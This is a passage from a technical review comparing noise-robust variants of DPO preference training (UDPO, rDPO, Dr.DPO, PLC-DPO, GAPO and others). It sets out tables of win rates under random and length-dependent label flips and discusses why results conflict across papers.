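| DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| cDPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| rDPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |
| α-UDPO | 86.3% | 85.4% | 77.2% |

UDPO had the highest average score at every flip rate. Dr.DPO scored slightly lower and DPO much lower. At a 40% flip rate, however, Dr.DPO scored highest on TL;DR with the Llama model, with 82.9% compared with 77.2% for UDPO.

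α-UDPO differs from UDPO only by a constant factor. The optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels such factors, so the two versions should perform about equally at the same setting. Their scores differed by up to two points on individual tests, which gives a rough idea of how much chance and the choice of setting can matter.

The comparison also slightly favours the newer losses, because the researchers tried three values of the noise setting at each noise level for every loss that had one, but ran DPO with one fixed β. Even with this advantage, cDPO scored below DPO on the original labels.

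On UltraFeedback without added label flips, UDPO scored 74.3% with Llama 3.1 8B and 60.6% with Qwen 3 8B, compared with 65.4% and 56.3% for DPO. IPO and rDPO were within about three points of UDPO on both models, and Dr.DPO barely improved on DPO.

Three human annotators also judged 100 answers from the Qwen model trained with 40% flips. On average, they preferred DPO's answers to the SFT model's 62.6% of the time and UDPO's answers to the SFT model's 67.6% of the time. GPT-5 also favored UDPO over DPO, but by nine points rather than five. With so few prompts, a five-point gap could be due to chance.

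### PLC-DPO's average of 60.5

The main evidence for PLC-DPO comes from 57 comparisons with DPO across three models, four training datasets and up to seven sets of test prompts. A Skywork reward model picked the better answer in each case. A method equal to DPO would score 50%.

| Training data | Comparisons | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 50.2 |
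| HH_Golden | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 52.7 |
| Nectar | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 48.5 |
| ORPO mixture | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 50.3 |

PLC-DPO averages 60.5, five points above the next best method, rDPO, at 55.5. rDPO ranks second only because of its HH_Golden score. Without that dataset, PLC-DPO averages 55.6, ROPO 49.5 and rDPO 47.1. The paper cites a method for controlling answer length as the source of its rDPO baseline, so the 55.5 may not be a result for the debiased loss.

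PLC-DPO makes its largest gain on HH_Golden, which is surprising for a label-correcting method. The dataset's chosen responses are high-quality rewrites, so few of its labels should be wrong. The win rate of 74.3 probably comes more from limiting DPO's large margins than from correcting errors. In the worked example, PLC-DPO also pushed a margin of 3 slightly downward.

Deliberate flips give a more direct test. The developers flipped labels in the Nectar and ORPO data and compared each method with DPO trained on the same corrupted labels, averaging over three sets of prompts:

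| Data | Flipped | PLC-DPO | ROPO | Dr.DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 0% | 50.0 | 25.9 | 46.2 | 48.3 |
| Nectar | 20% | 56.5 | 56.5 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Nectar | 30% | 72.3 | 69.3 | 54.3 | 48.1 |
| ORPO mixture | 0% | 50.9 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO mixture | 20% | 60.5 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| ORPO mixture | 30% | 69.5 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 41.5 |

Here PLC-DPO's advantage grows with the noise, as expected of a method that corrects labels. ROPO performed about as well as PLC-DPO on the flipped data, but much worse than DPO on the original Nectar labels. PLC-DPO's clearest advantage over ROPO is that it did not hurt performance when few labels needed correcting.

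The size of the gains depends on the judge. With the Skywork model as the judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback with PLC-DPO had a win rate over DPO of 61.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.9% on Vicuna, which has 80 prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, on 200 of the AlpacaEval prompts and all the Vicuna prompts, the win rates were 56.8% and 61.3%. ROPO's win rates with Claude were 56.5% and 55.0%, so PLC-DPO was only slightly ahead of ROPO on AlpacaEval.

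Results on the small Vicuna set also vary from run to run. Across three random seeds, PLC-DPO averaged 66.3 with a standard deviation of 7.0. DPO averaged 41.3 against a DPO model with a fixed seed, so a difference of several points on this test is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Removing the flipped state lowered PLC-DPO's average over four tests from 59.0 to 51.6, while removing the tied state lowered it only to 57.6. Without the warm-up and the confidence rule in step 5, the average was 48.9, worse than DPO's. The method therefore depends heavily on waiting until the policy has had time to learn and then correcting only some labels.

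### Where the papers disagree

The same losses can perform well in one paper and poorly in another. The table shows how often three of the older methods beat plain DPO trained on the same labels.

| Experiment | cDPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, original labels | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 20% and 40% random flips | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| *PLC-DPO*, original UltraFeedback labels | 3 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
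| *PLC-DPO*, 20% and 30% random flips | – | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Qu and colleagues, 20% to 40% random flips | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The *PLC-DPO* row for original labels covers three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with DPO's on 800 prompts. Their counts are wins minus losses, because many comparisons were ties.

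cDPO has the most consistent record, and it is a poor one. It usually lost to DPO on original labels, and it lost in every test by Qu and colleagues with added flips. The calculations above suggest a reason. If the labels are mostly right, smoothing holds back useful learning, and if many are wrong, it weakens the correct majority along with the errors.

The evidence on rDPO conflicts. It always beat DPO in two of the papers but usually lost in *PLC-DPO*, on both original and flipped labels. The doubtful citation in *PLC-DPO* may explain this, because a method for controlling length wouldn't be expected to tolerate flipped labels. Wang and colleagues also trained for three passes, which gives DPO more time to memorise wrong labels, while *PLC-DPO* used one. But Qu and colleagues found that rDPO helped after only one pass, so the number of passes can't be the whole explanation.

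IPO's results are just as inconsistent. It beat DPO by about ten points in UDPO's tests with 20% and 40% of labels flipped, but lost to DPO in all six comparisons by Qu and colleagues. Differences in tuning may explain this.

Kim and colleagues also found that plain DPO did best when no noise was added. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write scoring rules for a health programme in India that can offer only a limited number of phone calls to new and expectant mothers. GPT-4o-mini judged which rules best matched a health worker's stated priorities. DPO's rules won 55.0% of comparisons against the rules in the training data, while Dr.DPO's won 40.0% and DPO-PRO's won 35.3%.

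At 30% noise, the order reversed, with DPO at 45.0%, Dr.DPO at 54.8% and DPO-PRO at 63.9%. DPO-PRO scored almost 29 points higher with corrupted labels than with the original ones. Extra noise shouldn't improve a model that much, so the results must depend heavily on chance or some other feature of the set-up, which makes them weak evidence for either method.

In the same researchers' UltraFeedback tests, plain DPO didn't have the highest win rate even without added noise. Dr.DPO did when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and DPO-PRO did when a reward model judged them. At 30% noise, Dr.DPO led under both judges. DPO-PRO led at 60%, but at that rate most labels favour the worse response. A method that does well there has learned less from misleading data, which is useful but isn't the same as recovering the right preferences.

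### When flips depend on length

Most of these experiments flip labels at random, although natural errors may follow a pattern. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested random flips and length-dependent flips that make shorter answers look better than they are. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly.

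| Flipped labels | DPO, random | Dr.DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

Dr.DPO beat DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-based flips, it was ten points ahead at a 10% flip rate but fell behind at 20%, and from there on it did worse than guessing. The way it weights labels is a likely cause. Once the policy has learned that shorter answers are better, a correct label that favours a long answer looks like an error, so Dr.DPO gives that label less weight, which reinforces the false rule that shorter is better.

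The experiment covers one small model and measures ranking accuracy, not the quality of the model's answers. DPO's score rose when length-based flips increased from 10% to 20%, so individual figures are uncertain. The reversal is harder to dismiss because it appears at three consecutive noise rates.

Cho and colleagues propose GAPO, which tests for suspicious labels differently. It briefly shifts the model's parameters in the direction that reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall the most. With 20% length-based flips, GAPO scored 58.3%, the best of the three methods, but at 40% it only matched DPO. In a separate test with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were wrong, so the weights contain some information about errors, but most of the pairs given low weights are labelled correctly.

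UDPO's proof extends to flip rates that differ from pair to pair, as long as the largest rate is below one half and ε is at least that high. The UDPO paper also tests uneven noise in an experiment where pairs with similar reward scores were more likely to be flipped. At an average flip rate of 20%, the Qwen model's win rate was 77.9% with UDPO, 73.3% with rDPO and 68.7% with DPO. At 40%, the win rates were 68.0%, 63.7% and 56.4%.

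This kind of noise is more realistic than uniform flipping, but it doesn't include the harder case in which most labels for some kind of pair are wrong. If annotators choose the longer of two answers 70% of the time when the shorter one is better, the flip rate on those pairs is 70%, which is outside the range of the proof. No loss can recover the true preferences from those labels alone, because the same labels would also appear if people really preferred longer answers.

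Wang and colleagues point out that the original labels contain natural noise, so UDPO's gains without added flips may come from handling real errors. The gains could also arise because a gentler loss overfits less over three passes through the data. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to recheck a sample of the original labels and see whether UDPO improves most on the kinds of prompt where those labels are wrong.

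### A policy that grades its own labels

PLC-DPO has the same risk as Dr.DPO. If the policy learns a mistake early, its margins will contradict the correct labels, and the method may treat those labels as flipped. Further training would then reinforce the mistake.

When its developers tested it with 20% of the labels flipped, the flipped weight averaged 0.47 on the altered pairs and 0.20 on the rest. A randomly chosen altered pair had a higher weight than a randomly chosen unaltered pair 73% of the time. They also used 8,000 unaltered pairs from outside the training data to compare pairs whose labels contradicted a separate reward model's ranking with pairs whose labels matched it. In 78% of random comparisons, the pair with the contradicting label had the higher flipped weight.

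Those weights are useful, but they are far from cleanly separating altered pairs from unaltered ones. Unaltered pairs are four times as common, so they receive about 62% of the total flipped weight. Some of them have natural errors, since the reward model disagreed with 23% of the original labels. The outside check isn't fully independent of the main results, because the same Skywork reward model judged both.

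The developers also found that the first fifth of training accounts for only 1.9% of the total correction, so early mistakes have little direct influence. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% figure almost unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0 to 73.6. If early corrections had been reinforcing the policy's own errors, delaying them should have made flipped labels easier to detect.

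That is reasonable evidence against runaway self-confirmation under these conditions. But a longer warm-up can't help if DPO learns a false rule from the labels during that time. The developers acknowledge that margins can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors, and they did not test label flips that depend on length.

One of their other experiments gives more cause for concern. They flipped labels on what they call hard pairs and checked whether those pairs received higher flipped weights than the others:

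| Flipped labels | Average flipped weight, altered pairs | Average flipped weight, other pairs | Chance that an altered pair ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 59% |

When 5% or 10% of the labels were flipped, PLC-DPO rated the flipped labels as more reliable than the rest. The PLC-DPO paper says this measure shouldn't count as detection accuracy, since the other pairs contain natural errors too. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the flipped labels were rated higher. The policy's margins may already have favored the response that the original labels rejected, in which case flipping those labels would have made them match the margins.

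The policy's margins can also become less useful as more labels are wrong, which is when correction matters most. On TL;DR, with 20% of labels wrong, the network trained by Qu and colleagues gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% wrong, the weights were 0.56 and 0.41. On the dialogue data, they were 0.52 and 0.50 at 40%, so the network barely separated correct pairs from flipped ones.

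Ties are even harder to recognise. With a trained model, PLC-DPO assigned pairs with exactly equal scores an average tied weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for ordinary pairs, and the clean weight on the equal pairs was still 0.71. On MultiPref, the tied weight rose from 0.081 when annotators agreed to 0.100 when most of them chose a tie. These differences are statistically reliable but very small. In the injected-tie test described earlier, PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of ties rose to 30%, but the tied weights are too small for the tied state to have contributed much. The clean and flipped losses partly cancel on an uncertain pair, which may explain more of the gain.

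None of these losses can fix low-quality pairs, because they correct only mistakes about which response is better. When trained on the original Helpful and Harmless data, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 87.8% on prompts from the same dataset about 45% of the way through training, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the other methods. Every method then got worse, which the developers attribute to training responses that were poorer than those the policy could already write.
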